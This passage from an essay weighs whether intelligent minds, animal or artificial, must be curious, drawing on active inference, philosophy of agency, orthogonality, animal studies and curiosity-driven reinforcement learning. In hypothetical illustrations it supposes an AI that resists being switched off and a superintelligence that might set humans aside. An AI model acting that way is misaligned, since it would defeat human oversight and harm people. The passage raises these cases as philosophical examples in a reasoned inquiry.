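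Warmth adds −log₂ 0.7, or about 0.51 bits, to the preference term, and cold adds −log₂ 0.3, or about 1.74 bits. The preference term averages about 1.13 bits for both door B and door C. But door B also offers 1 bit of information gain, which lowers its G to about 0.13, so the agent opens door B. It would do so even if it would never return and couldn't use what it learned.

Expected free energy is quite different from the value of information because it counts every bit of information in its own right, whether or not that bit might change what the agent does. An agent that minimises expected free energy therefore has a curiosity drive as well as curious behaviour.

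The drive may be weak, though. If the preference for warmth rises from 0.7 to 0.8, doors A and B tie, and above 0.8 the agent takes the warm room. The agent can learn at most 1 bit from door B, but its preference for one outcome over another can be arbitrarily strong. An agent with a strong enough preference for making paperclips would hardly ever explore for the sake of it.

The usual argument that a persisting system must minimise G is that an organism that minimises free energy must expect to go on doing so, and so can consistently expect to follow only plans that keep its future free energy low. Millidge and colleagues reply that this doesn't settle which formula measures future free energy. They argue that the ordinary formula extends naturally to one they call the free energy of the future, which lacks the credit that G gives for learning. G is the free energy of the future minus the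 information gain, so on their account the drive to explore was "present by construction" and didn't follow from the theory.

They also propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which measures how far the agent's predicted future is from its desired one. The table gives the scores for the three doors in bits. The agent opens the door with the lowest score.

| Door | Expected free energy (G) | Free energy of the future | Free energy of the expected future |
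| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: always warm | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| B: always warm or always cold, agent doesn't know which | 0.13 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| C: warm or cold at random | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.13 |

Millidge and colleagues describe an agent that minimises the free energy of the future as trying to explore as little as possible. In this example it merely ignores information, since it scores doors B and C the same and chooses the warm room. An agent using their replacement formula is also indifferent between B and C, but because the formula rewards unpredictable outcomes as well as informative ones. It would value a faulty heater as much as a discovery, like a mind that watches a fair coin forever.

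These formulas look almost alike, but agents that follow them treat the unknown very differently, and we can't tell which formula a system follows just from the fact that it persists. Millidge and colleagues leave open which formula the free-energy principle requires, if any, and allow that the original, continuous-time version of the theory might still yield a derivation of the drive. They also suspect that the best way to explore will come from modelling how what an agent learns now will help it many steps later, which sounds more like the value of information than a fixed bonus for learning.

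Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) also have to add the drive to gather information to the ordinary formula. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, they recover G from ordinary free energy by adding "epistemic priors" to the agent's model. These priors favor plans that could lead to many different states, states that produce clear observations, and observations that teach the agent how its world works. Nuijten and colleagues conclude that the priors are necessary and sufficient for the information-gathering that distinguishes active inference from ordinary planning of the same kind.

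Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, instead requires the agent's plans to yield a minimum amount of information on average. A weight on information gain enforces this minimum. The agent behaves exactly as if it were minimising G when the weight is 1. If its plans would meet the minimum anyway, the weight is 0 and the drive to gain information "switches off entirely".

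Kouw sets the minimum equal to the entropy of the agent's preferences, a measure of how spread out they are. For the agent at the doors, the minimum would be 0.88 bits. An agent that wanted one outcome and almost nothing else would have a minimum close to zero, so even in this version of the theory it would have little or no drive to learn.

Kouw tested the agent in a simulated maze where the reward was in either the left or right arm, and a cue elsewhere in the maze showed which. Over 200 trials, agents with an information term always checked the cue and reached the rewarding arm. A planner that gave no value to information reached it in 82% of trials. The term is useful in that maze, but a planner that calculated how much the cue would help it later would also have had a reason to check.

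Friston continues to defend expected free energy. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) introduce it through the agent's prior beliefs about which paths it will take. They also claim that "one cannot learn to be curious". They argue that how informative an action is depends on the agent's current beliefs, which change as it learns, so no fixed rule from observations to actions can capture an action's informativeness. If they are right, evolution or a designer has to build curiosity in, which suggests that a machine could also be built without it.

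"Curiosity" may not name a motive in active inference. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) uses the word for the way behaviour depends on beliefs, and describes systems that "look as if they have agency". A machine that studies tides only to help it count sand might look that way too. On this reading, active inference describes curious behaviour but doesn't establish whether the system finds learning rewarding.

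### Whether agents must want to understand themselves

The philosopher J. David Velleman argued in *Practical Reflection* (1989) that people constantly want to know what they are doing. We rarely notice this desire because it's nearly always satisfied. But if you were walking up a street and suddenly realised you had no idea where you were going, you would probably stop until you remembered. Velleman used a case like this to support his argument.

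Velleman thinks this wish separates an action from something that merely happens to us, such as a twitch or a slip of the tongue. It's an unusual desire for knowledge because you can satisfy it by making your own beliefs true. If you expect to go to the bakery because you are out of bread, you will understand what you're doing if you go there, but not if you turn into the car park next door. You therefore have an extra reason to do what you expected to do. In Velleman's view, action aims at self-understanding the way belief aims at truth. A creature without this aim could still move around and get what it wanted, but it wouldn't fully be an agent.

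If Velleman is right, at least one desire for knowledge comes with agency. That would partly answer the objection that a mind can investigate things without wanting to know about them.

David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) raised what has become the standard objection. Even if Velleman has correctly described what it takes to be an agent, we can imagine a "shmagent", which is very much like an agent but lacks the required aim. If you tell it that it isn't an agent, it can ask why it should want to be one. Similarly, someone who moves chess pieces without trying to checkmate anybody may not be playing chess, but that gives him no reason to start trying unless he already has a reason to play.

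Defenders of the view answer that agency differs from chess because nobody can opt out of it, a reply Luca Ferrero developed in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009). You can leave a chess game and think about whether to go back, but thinking about whether to be an agent already involves acting as one. The shmagent can't ask for a reason from outside agency, since asking for and weighing reasons is part of what we mean by agency. Enoch's side replies that being unable to stop doing something doesn't give you a reason to care about doing it well, just as a prisoner forced to play chess all day might still have no reason to want to win.

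The inescapability reply seems strong against a person who demands a reason, but it is much less useful for predicting what a machine will do, because a machine might never ask for one. A system that designs factories, outbids its competitors and avoids being switched off will have the same effects on the world whether or not Velleman would call it an agent. If it counts as an agent only when it wants to understand itself, we have to look inside it to find out whether it is one. Jaanus faces the same difficulty when he includes the desire to explore in his definition of a mind.

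The desire is also narrow. An agent can make itself easier to understand by learning more about itself, or by living in a way that needs little explanation. A machine that makes titanium cubes all day because it wants titanium cubes understands what it's doing. It has no need to study distant galaxies, and may have a mild reason not to, since it would then have to explain to itself why it was studying them. So even if every agent has Velleman's aim, that would lead agents to seek one kind of self-knowledge, and perhaps to behave curiously to get it, but it wouldn't give them a general love of discovery.

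Velleman has argued that people need to make sense to one another as well as to themselves. He thinks this need draws them towards common ways of living and something like morality, without guaranteeing either. This effect depends on living among others whose understanding you need, so it might be very weak for a machine that was much more powerful than everyone around it, or that could pass its plans directly to copies of itself.

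### Whether all minds that can explain are of one kind

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to create any explanation that any other being could. He compares them to universal computers. A pocket calculator can do only a few jobs, but a computer that can run any program can compute anything a more powerful one can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks something similar happened with explanation, in that a creature either can or can't create new explanations without limit, and humans can. Other minds might think faster or remember more, but he thinks humans could make up for such differences with better tools.

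It follows, in his view, that no superintelligence could have thoughts that are beyond us in the way algebra is beyond a dog. An artificial mind able to create explanations would be a person, whatever it was made of. This directly challenges the idea that advanced machines might be utterly alien.

But even if all such minds are equally able to explain things, the comparison with computers suggests that they needn't be equally eager to. Two identical laptops can run all the same programs, but one might be used for a company's payroll and the other for predicting the weather. You can't work out which program either is running from the fact that both are universal. According to Deutsch, all humans are universal explainers, yet some spend decades classifying beetles and others have little interest in them.

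A good reply in Deutsch's defence is that nobody can create an explanation by following a recipe, because if the recipe were already known, the explanation would hardly be new. Someone has to notice that something is wrong with current ideas, guess at an improvement and criticise the guess. A mind that never found anything puzzling would never begin. Perhaps being interested in problems is part of the ability to solve them, in which case a mind without any curiosity could not be a universal explainer.

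This shows that an explainer must treat some things as problems, but not that it must enjoy them or treat everything as a problem. The cube-making machine could do excellent physics because gaps in its theory of metals reduced the number of cubes it could make, yet never wonder why the Roman Empire fell. So universality supports curious behaviour wherever an explanation would be useful. It supports a drive to be curious only if creative thought is impossible without one, which is a claim about how minds work rather than what they can compute.

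Deutsch also gives a reason to expect advanced minds to reach a shared outlook. He thinks that moral knowledge exists and grows in the same way as scientific knowledge, through guesses and criticism, and that all evils come from not knowing enough. If so, a mind that can improve its explanations without limit can also improve its values. On this view, it would be odd for the paperclip maximiser to be brilliant at criticising every idea except the idea that it should make paperclips.

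The mixture is odd but doesn't seem impossible. To criticise a goal, you need a standard that it fails to meet. When humans criticise their own goals, they usually find that one conflicts with something else they care about, as when a father realises that working late to provide for his children means he never sees them. A machine that cared only about cubes would have no other concern to conflict with that one. It might explain superbly why humans consider its life pointless and how human morality developed, and still go on making cubes. Deutsch's conclusion requires moral truths that would motivate any mind that understood them, and philosophers were arguing about whether such truths exist long before there were computers.

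### Kant, Hume and the orthogonality thesis

David Hume thought that reason alone couldn't give us ends. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, so if you believe it's raining and it isn't, you should change your belief. But if you want rain for your garden and the sky is clear, you haven't made a mistake, and you might turn on the sprinkler. Kantians think desires can also be criticized in this way. According to *What might superintelligences value?*, an article on Oxford University Press's blog, they hold that some things are worth wanting and others aren't, so more knowledge should change what you want, and the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge.

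A reader who commented on the article objected to its account of Hume and Kant. Hume never denied that facts can change desires. If you want to drink what's in a glass because you think it's gin, you will stop wanting to when you learn that it's gasoline. The reader added that Kant's basic moral principle is purely formal and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end.

In the gin example, learning that the glass holds gasoline changes an instrumental goal (drinking from this glass) but not the final goal (a pleasant drink). Two agents who learn the same facts will often correct their instrumental goals in this way. But for them to converge on an outlook, knowledge would also have to change what they want for its own sake.

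Some philosophers think that reason would lead to shared ends. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that what we have reason to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, with no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones. He thought that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do. One piece of evidence is that moral argument sometimes changes minds, as it did for many people who argued over slavery. But this is evidence of convergence among humans, who already share feelings such as sympathy and resentment. It doesn't show whether a mind without those feelings would come to have the same desires.

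The Oxford University Press article makes a more speculative argument. A superintelligence would find knowledge useful whatever its goals, and wouldn't be satisfied with our shallow understanding of the universe, so it would investigate further. It might then discover a God, a cosmic purpose or some other source of values, and freely give up its old goals in favour of what it had found. The article points out that we can't rule out such a source of values until we understand the universe ourselves.

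This argument doesn't require a curiosity drive. A machine could begin investigating in order to make paperclips, and what it found could then change its goals. But the argument does require that there be some fact to discover, and that discovering it would change the desires of every rational agent that did so. We have no example of such a fact, so it's hard to say how likely either condition is.

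Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This agrees with Hume, at least in its conclusion. Bostrom allows only some weak limits. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Hume's theory would support the thesis by separating what a mind believes from what it wants. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could still be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate us by themselves. An intelligent agent might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation. It might also be extremely intelligent and never form those beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires, yet still steered the world towards some result.

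He also distinguishes intelligence, meaning skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, from rationality in any richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit called this irrational, and most people would probably agree, but the man might still be superb at planning. Similarly, even if some moral facts would move every fully rational being, a machine could be powerful without being fully rational.

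Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022) that people who fear superintelligence rely on two different ideas of intelligence. They first assume a general intelligence like ours, only greater, to explain how a machine could outdo us at everything. They then switch to an instrumental intelligence, which never reflects on its goals, to explain why the machine would keep pursuing a foolish one. But humans can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, so Müller and Cannon think a machine that could do everything we can should be able to ask this too.

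It seems right that a highly intelligent machine could question its goals, but that ability doesn't determine what it would conclude. The cube-maker might consider whether cubes are worth making, judge them by the only standard it has, and decide that they are. Reflection would bring its goals closer to ours only if it were moved by a standard independent of its present goals. Kantians and Humeans disagree about whether reason provides such a standard. David Chalmers had already described both possibilities in *The Singularity* (2010). If the Humeans are right, we can infer little about a system's values from its intelligence, so its designers have to attend to both. If the Kantians are right, a sufficiently intelligent machine might be moral because it was rational.

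Kant himself comes closest to an argument for curiosity when he discusses a man who prefers pleasure to developing his talents. In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that a rational being necessarily wills the development of its capacities, because they are useful for all sorts of possible purposes. This might support a broad education, but for much the same reason as decision theory does, because you can't foresee everything you will need. It doesn't imply that a rational being must find learning rewarding or value knowledge for its own sake.

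The Kantian view is therefore a better argument for a shared outlook than for a curiosity drive, and that outlook might not include much concern for us. The Oxford University Press article warns that it is anthropocentric to assume that values shared by all rational beings would be friendly to humans. A superintelligence might find a purpose, or even a God, to which humans are irrelevant. The article also suggests that trying to build a friendly machine could backfire. To be reliably friendly, a machine would have to understand from the inside what it's like to have goals and to suffer, so it would have to be a rational agent, and Kantian convergence would then apply to it. It might one day conclude that we don't matter and reluctantly set us aside.

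The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so even if the Kantians are wrong, it doesn't imply that incurious or hostile minds are likely. Bostrom says he isn't claiming that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any goal we chose. Nearly every combination could be possible even if evolution and engineers kept producing only a few. If curiosity tended to appear in one evolved species after another, that would be compatible with the thesis and would be better evidence of which minds to expect.

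## Curiosity in animals

In a study published in 1966, the psychologists Stephen Glickman and Richard Sroges put objects into the cages of more than 200 zoo animals from over 100 species and recorded what the animals did with them. Improbable Research's *How curious is the kangaroo (and other animals)* (2015) lists the objects: a pair of wooden blocks, two lengths of steel chain, two pieces of dowel, two lengths of rubber tubing and a crumpled ball of white paper, all scaled roughly to the size of the animal. Carnivores and primates investigated the objects more than herbivores did, and reptiles reacted least.

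In *Control and complexity in novel object enrichment*, Sambrook and Buchanan-Smith relate these differences to how the animals live. A hunter has to find food that hides or runs away, while a grazing antelope often has food all around it. The ranking, with monkeys near the top and lizards at the bottom, may therefore not reflect intelligence. Elephants also eat plants, for example, and they are generally considered intelligent. The method may also have favoured some species, because an animal with hands can do more with a length of chain than one with hooves.

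Later tests don't produce a neat ranking either. In *Curious creatures*, Hall, Melfi and colleagues (2018) offered novel objects to several zoo species, including ring-tailed lemurs and little penguins. The Barbary sheep ignored the objects, as the 1966 results would suggest, but so did the red-tailed black cockatoos, which are parrots, one of the cleverest groups of birds. The cockatoos may not have been interested in those particular objects.

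In a comparison of captive primates described by the University of Girona, the species were equally likely to interact with new objects. Macaques were less likely than the others to interact with objects in general, but capuchins, which are small monkeys, did so as readily as gorillas. *Curiosity in zebrafish (Danio rerio)* (Franks, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reports that even these small fish, kept in six tanks, readily approached the 30 new objects they were shown.

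### Wild and captive orang-utans

Differences between species are hard to interpret because species differ in many ways at once. Orang-utans allow a better comparison, since the same species lives in forests and in zoos.

Forss, Schuppli and colleagues (2015), in *Contrasting responses to novelty by wild and captive orangutans*, put unfamiliar objects on platforms in the forest canopy of Borneo and Sumatra and filmed them with motion-triggered cameras. The wild apes came closer as the objects grew familiar, but avoided touching them during many encounters over several months. Forss also built imitation nests in Sumatra and filled them with things no wild orang-utan would have seen, such as a Swiss flag, plastic fruit and an orang-utan doll. Only two adolescents ever touched anything. Orang-utans in two zoos approached immediately when offered some of the same objects.

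So a highly intelligent animal can spend months near something new and leave it alone. The zoo apes show that the species has the capacity for curiosity, but whether an individual expresses it seems to depend on how it has lived. This counts against the view that curious behaviour follows from intelligence, because wild orang-utans are by nature no less intelligent than their relatives in zoos.

One explanation for the difference is that captive apes have more spare time and energy, because they have no predators to watch for and don't need to spend the day looking for fruit. The Max Planck Society's *Zoo life boosts curiosity*, about a newer comparison of wild and zoo-housed animals, emphasizes this explanation. Forss and colleagues add that orang-utans prefer to learn from others what is safe. In *The reluctant innovator*, van Schaik, Burkart and colleagues (2016) describe young orang-utans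 as highly neophobic, meaning afraid of new things, and argue that they acquire virtually all their skills through exploration that other orang-utans prompt. A young ape in the wild can learn what to eat by watching its mother, but she can't show it that an unfamiliar object like a Swiss flag is safe. Zoo apes see keepers handle strange objects all day without harm.

*Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys* helps to separate these explanations by comparing captive monkeys with wild ones that were used to people and wild ones that weren't. All the wild monkeys faced similar risks, but those used to people responded more positively to unfamiliar items. This suggests getting used to humans and their belongings matters more than safety or free time, at least for vervets. It might also mean that the monkeys had learned to trust human things without becoming much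 more curious about new things in general.

In *Curiosity boosts orang-utan problem-solving ability*, Damerius, Graber and colleagues (2017) tested 61 captive orang-utans. They measured curiosity with five tasks involving novelty and exploration, then gave the apes problems that required tool use, self-control, causal reasoning or a change of strategy. Apes that had received human care, or had lived with other orang-utans, were more curious. Only curiosity predicted how well an ape solved the problems. The researchers concluded that captivity brings out this curiosity, which wild orang-utans rarely show.

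In a larger study, *Orientation toward humans predicts cognitive performance in orang-utans*, Damerius, Forss and colleagues (2017) gave 103 captive apes a box containing honey. The easiest of its four subtasks was to remove a stick, and the hardest was to push a rope down a curved channel. The median ape completed one subtask, 11 completed none, and 10 completed the rope subtask.

The time an ape spent exploring the box accounted for 9% of the variation in success, while the variety of things it tried accounted for 27%. The variety of things it tried on the relevant parts of the box, such as feeling along the channel, accounted for 36%. Apes that took more interest in an unfamiliar human in a separate test tended to explore the box in more ways, even though nobody was in the room at the time. A few apes that had grown up in the forest showed little interest in humans, regardless of how long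 they had since spent in captivity, so the researchers suggested that the change has to happen early in life. That suggestion rests on very few animals, and none of the apes in the study had been randomly assigned to their upbringings.

The argument that intelligent minds must become curious assumes that intelligence causes curiosity. The orang-utan researchers instead propose that contact with humans makes apes explore more, and that the experience they gain makes them better at solving problems. If so, curious individuals should tend to be more intelligent even if intelligence does not cause curiosity. This fits the idea, raised in reply to Soares, that a developing mind may need curiosity to become capable.

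However, better problem-solvers don't always explore more boldly. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran and Bornean orang-utans in zoos. The Sumatrans solved problems better but explored more cautiously and less roughly.

### Paying for useless information

An animal that picks up a new object might be looking for food or a tool, so tests with new objects can show curious behaviour without showing that the animal has a curiosity drive. To test for the drive, researchers offer an animal information it can't use.

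In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) trained two rhesus macaques to choose between two coloured targets by looking at one. A few seconds later the monkey got a big or a small drink of water, with equal chances whichever target it had chosen. Choosing one colour brought up a symbol that showed which drink was coming, while choosing the other brought up a random symbol. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other almost always.

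The two sizes were equally likely, so the informative symbol supplied 1 bit of information. But the value of that information was zero, because the monkey had nothing left to decide and its choice couldn't affect the water.

The symbol might still have been useful, because a monkey that knew a big drink was coming could get its mouth ready and perhaps enjoy the water more. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka therefore ran a second experiment in which an informative symbol always appeared well before the water, and the monkey chose only whether to see it immediately or after a delay. Both monkeys preferred to see it immediately. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices.

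They also recorded from 47 neurons that they took to be dopamine neurons, which typically fire when things turn out better than expected. The neurons that responded to a symbol that signaled a big drink also tended to respond to the target that signaled information was coming. The monkey with the stronger preference for information had the stronger neural response to that target. The brain seemed to treat the prospect of information as a reward, much like the prospect of water.

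In *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015) had macaques choose between gambles that differed in how much water they could win and in whether they would learn the result early. According to the University of Rochester, where Blanchard and Hayden worked, the monkeys took the informative gamble even when it offered up to 25% less water. Hayden compared this to preferring a scratch card to a ticket for the evening draw when both pay out at the same time.

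An agent that investigated only when it calculated that the benefit would exceed what it gave up wouldn't sacrifice even a drop of water for an answer that couldn't change its next action. It might do so by mistake at first, but these monkeys played the same game many times and had plenty of chances to learn that early news got them nothing. They behaved as if finding out were worth something in itself, as we would expect if curiosity were a drive.

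The purpose of the drive is less clear. *To know or not to know* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews similar experiments on other species, in which the informative option often yields less reward than the alternative.

| Animal | Does it prefer information it can't use? |
| --- | --- |
| Rhesus macaques | Yes, even at the cost of some water |
| Rats | Yes, but not when it is very costly |
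| Pigeons and starlings | Yes, even when the informative option pays five times less |
| Goldfish | No, although they learned how the task worked |
| Invertebrates | Nobody has published a test |

Pigeons give up more for information than rats do, which we would not expect if this preference simply increased with intelligence. They might be seeking a pleasant signal instead of information. A signal that always comes before food can become pleasant, just as the sound of a tin opener can please a cat. The informative option sometimes produces that signal, so an animal that is pleased by good news more than it is disappointed by bad news will choose that option even if it doesn't care about knowledge.

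Pigeons fit this explanation fairly well, because they don't seem interested in information when only the bad outcomes are clearly signalled. Rats fit it less well, because they prefer the informative option even when there is no obvious signal that food is coming.

A related idea is that animals want early news of a reward because it gives them longer to enjoy the prospect. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* applies this idea to an experiment in which macaques preferred a target that always showed whether a big drink was coming to one that did so half the time, and liked a target that never did so least. But a wish to reduce uncertainty would produce the same preferences. Both motives may be present, as *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* (2016) concludes from how monkeys search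 for symbols that predict rewards.

Researchers who work with starlings explain the preference through foraging. In the wild, a bird that learns it won't catch a particular insect can leave and look for another, so early news is useful. In the laboratory, the bird has to wait for the next trial, but it still chooses as though it could leave. Ajuwon and colleagues count this as an alternative to curiosity, but it also explains how natural selection could build a drive. An animal that evolved to like early news would still like it in a cage where the news was useless.

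Only the explanation about preparing for the reward requires the animal to calculate how it can use the information, and the macaque experiment with the delayed symbol largely rules that explanation out. The others differ on whether the animal finds learning rewarding or only finds good news rewarding. Ajuwon and colleagues think the macaques offer the best evidence for something like human curiosity. Because wanting to know about the next drink is a narrow sort of curiosity, they would like to see animals seek other kinds of information, such as facts about their companions or the layout of their habitat.

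Even the macaque results are evidence only of a drive, and not of valuing knowledge for its own sake.

### Octopuses and crows

Macaques, rats and humans are all mammals and may have inherited the same drive from a common ancestor. If so, they count as one piece of evidence that intelligent animals become curious, not three. Corvids (crows, ravens, jays and their relatives) are more independent evidence, because their ancestors split from ours more than 300 million years ago and they evolved complex cognition separately. Octopuses are even more independent evidence, because their lineage split from the vertebrates about 500 million years ago.

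The evidence that corvids explore is good. The biologist Bernd Heinrich reported in 1995 that young, hand-raised ravens sought out new items he had placed among the leaves and twigs, and soon lost interest in the inedible ones. Wild adult ravens, though, can be extremely wary of anything new. Many observers have also watched ravens play, for instance by sliding down snowy slopes.

Ajuwon and colleagues describe a test of surprise in which researchers performed a version of the cups-and-balls trick for Eurasian jays, secretly swapping the food under a cup. The jays spent longer inspecting the cups when the food wasn't what they expected. They were curious in the sense that they investigated something surprising, but a jay that has lost a favourite food also has an obvious reason to look for it.

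Octopuses explore by feeling their way into holes and handling unfamiliar objects at length, but the evidence that they play is weaker. In 1999 the psychologist Jennifer Mather and the biologist Roland Anderson described giving a floating pill bottle to eight giant Pacific octopuses. Two of them repeatedly blew jets of water at it, sending it across the tank until the current brought it back. They gained nothing obvious from this except the activity itself. But only two animals did it, and the tank was bare, so boredom might explain the behavior.

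Nobody appears to have offered an octopus or a crow the choice that the macaques had. Ajuwon and colleagues recommend testing jays and cuttlefish, and note that if cuttlefish gave up rewards for useless information, it would suggest that a drive for information itself had evolved more than once. For now, the case that exploration evolved separately alongside complex cognition is strong, the case for play is weaker, and a drive for information itself is untested in both corvids and cephalopods.

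### When curiosity pays

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI and statistics, was the commenter under Soares's post who doubted that a robot cat would need to play. He also published the comment on his website as *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. He begins from the idea that reward is enough, meaning that a learner will acquire whatever abilities increase its reward and no others. On this view, curiosity, like any other ability, appears only when all the conditions that make it rewarding are met.

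Branwen's first condition is novelty that an animal can exploit. If the surroundings never change, evolution can make the right behaviour innate, and if they change too fast, anything the animal learns is soon out of date. The animal must also be able to act on what it learns. Branwen remarks that plants are never curious and that herbivores aren't very curious. Next, the animal must live long enough for the benefits of learning to make up for the time and effort spent on it, which would explain why the young are more curious than the old. Finally, it needs a memory, or it will lose each discovery.

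An animal gains from learning only if it lives long enough to use what it learns. If learning to open a new kind of nut takes 10 hours and then saves 5 minutes a day, the animal needs 120 days to recover the time it spent. Learning is therefore worthwhile for an animal with 10 years left to live, but not for one with a month left.

The zoo results roughly agree with the condition about exploitable novelty, because a hunter can do more with a discovery than a grazer can. Wild orang-utans are harder to explain. Forss et al. (2019), in *Differences in novel food response between Pongo*, call it paradoxical that most great apes have highly varied diets and yet are rather neophobic in the wild. An ape with a varied diet should have much to gain from trying new foods, but it may also risk death, since a new fruit can be poisonous. The orang-utans suggest that Branwen's list should include danger,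 which it currently omits.

The evidence on lifespan is mixed. Young ravens explore and adult ravens are wary, as the condition implies. But young wild orang-utans, with decades ahead of them, avoid exploring alone, and age did not affect how the captive apes did with the honey box. Common octopuses explore a lot, though they live only a year or two. The condition can still hold, because what matters is how soon the benefits of learning outweigh the effort, and an octopus that learns to open a clam today can use the skill tomorrow.

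Memory may be necessary for curiosity, but it isn't sufficient. Jays can recall incidental details of their surroundings more than 24 hours later, and cuttlefish remember particular events. But the goldfish also remembered which option was informative, and still showed no preference for it. No one has removed one of these conditions from a curious species and watched curiosity disappear over many generations, so the animal evidence can only be consistent with Branwen's list or in tension with it. Simulations with evolved rewards can test such conditions more directly.

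### The argument from copying

A kitten trips over its own paws when it tries to pounce. An adult cat that hunted so badly would starve, so the kitten has to practise while its mother still feeds it. Branwen argues that this practice is necessary only because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into a kitten, and the cat's genes can't carry everything it has learned.

If a kitten needs 1,000 pounces to learn to hunt, 10,000 kittens need 10 million between them, and their own kittens will need millions more. But if one robot cat made the 1,000 pounces, its makers could copy the trained network into 10,000 other robots. Each copy would only need to adjust to small differences in its new body, which Branwen expects to take seconds or minutes. The robots could also pool their experience, so if one fell, all of them could learn from it.

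Kittens may not play in order to learn to hunt. The biologist Tim Caro reported in 1980 that cats that had played with objects as kittens were no better at catching prey than cats that hadn't. Play may have other benefits, such as strength or social skills, or it may help with only some kinds of hunting. But if kittens don't play in order to learn to hunt, we can't tell whether a robot cat would play from the fact that it could learn to hunt by copying.

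Orang-utans provide a partial test of the wider argument, since a young orang-utan can learn some of what its mother knows by watching her. If this learning replaces exploration, apes with more to copy should explore less. The caution of young wild orang-utans fits this prediction. So does the curiosity of octopuses, which must find everything out for themselves because their mothers die at around the time the eggs hatch.

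But in a comparison of wild orang-utans, Schuppli, Forss and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of sociability on exploratory tendency and innovation repertoires*, found that members of a sociable Sumatran population watched one another closely more often than members of a less sociable Bornean one, and that both the Sumatran young and adults also explored more. Watching seems to give an ape things to try, perhaps because it is an incomplete form of copying. An ape that sees another use a stick still has to learn how to hold it, whereas a robot with a copied network would already have that skill.

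Copying doesn't make exploration unnecessary, because someone has to find things out before others can copy them. Branwen answers that no individual needs to be curious. A fleet of robots could try actions at random, or learn from records of humans making mistakes. Each robot could even commit to a single theory of the world and act on it until the robot succeeded or was destroyed, and the fleet would learn from the results. An observer might call the fleet curious, even though no robot in it had any interest in theories other than its own.

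Every animal in these studies evolved by natural selection and has a single body, and most of what it has learned is lost when it dies. This is true even of octopuses, whose minds are about as different from ours as any animal's. Testing more species would therefore tell us more about what evolution produces in mortal animals, but it couldn't separate the effects of intelligence from the effects of being an evolved, mortal animal.

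## Experiments with learning machines

Curiosity is easier to isolate in machines than in animals, since nobody can raise two orang-utans that differ only in whether they enjoy finding things out. Engineers can build two copies of a learner, reward only one for novelty, and compare how they do. They can also leave that reward out and see whether curiosity appears anyway.

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It gradually changes its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more total reward. A designer decides what earns reward, such as scoring points in a video game.

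Trial and error works badly when rewards are rare. Imagine a box with six buttons that opens only when the agent presses eight in the right order. Random pressing has about a 1 in 1.7 million chance of working on each attempt, and until it works every attempt scores zero, so the agent has nothing to learn from. Designers can get round this by adding an intrinsic reward, a training signal for novelty, surprise or learning and not for the task itself. The agent then tries to maximise

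r = r_task + β × r_int

where r_int is the intrinsic reward and β sets how much it counts. If the right first button turns on a light that the agent hasn't seen before, the agent now has a reason to press it again and try something else afterwards.

*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) reports Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan's criterion for distinguishing intrinsic rewards from ordinary, or extrinsic, ones. An extrinsic reward is a fixed function of the environment, whereas an intrinsic reward depends on how new information compares with what the agent has already met. A coin in a game is worth the same the hundredth time you collect it, but you learn almost nothing from looking at a painting for the hundredth time.

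### Rewards for surprise

The simplest intrinsic reward is prediction error. The agent keeps a model that predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of the mistake:

r_int = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖²

Deepak Pathak and colleagues popularized this idea with *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). An agent rewarded for errors in predicting every pixel could earn reward by watching leaves move in the wind, so they trained a network to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. This task requires only the features of the scene that the agent's actions affect. The agent earned reward for errors in predicting those features.

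Their agent learned to get through more than 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. with no reward for points or progress. It also learned to kill or dodge enemies, since an agent that dies early sees less of the level. It had trouble getting much further because of a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. An agent that keeps falling in never sees the other side, so its curiosity can't draw it there.

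Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments for their *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They withheld the signal that a game had ended, so that the agents couldn't use it as a hint about how well they were playing. The agents avoided dying anyway, because death sent them back to the start, where they could already predict what would happen. One Mario agent reached 11 levels. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, they learned to keep the rally going.

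These results show how much an agent can achieve with only a curiosity drive, but the researchers built that drive in. Video games also favor curiosity. Their designers put new scenery behind obstacles, so a player who seeks novelty tends to make progress, and Burda and colleagues noted how closely curiosity matched the games' own rewards. Most jobs don't reward novelty in this way. For example, opening every unfamiliar folder would not help an accountant finish the accounts sooner.

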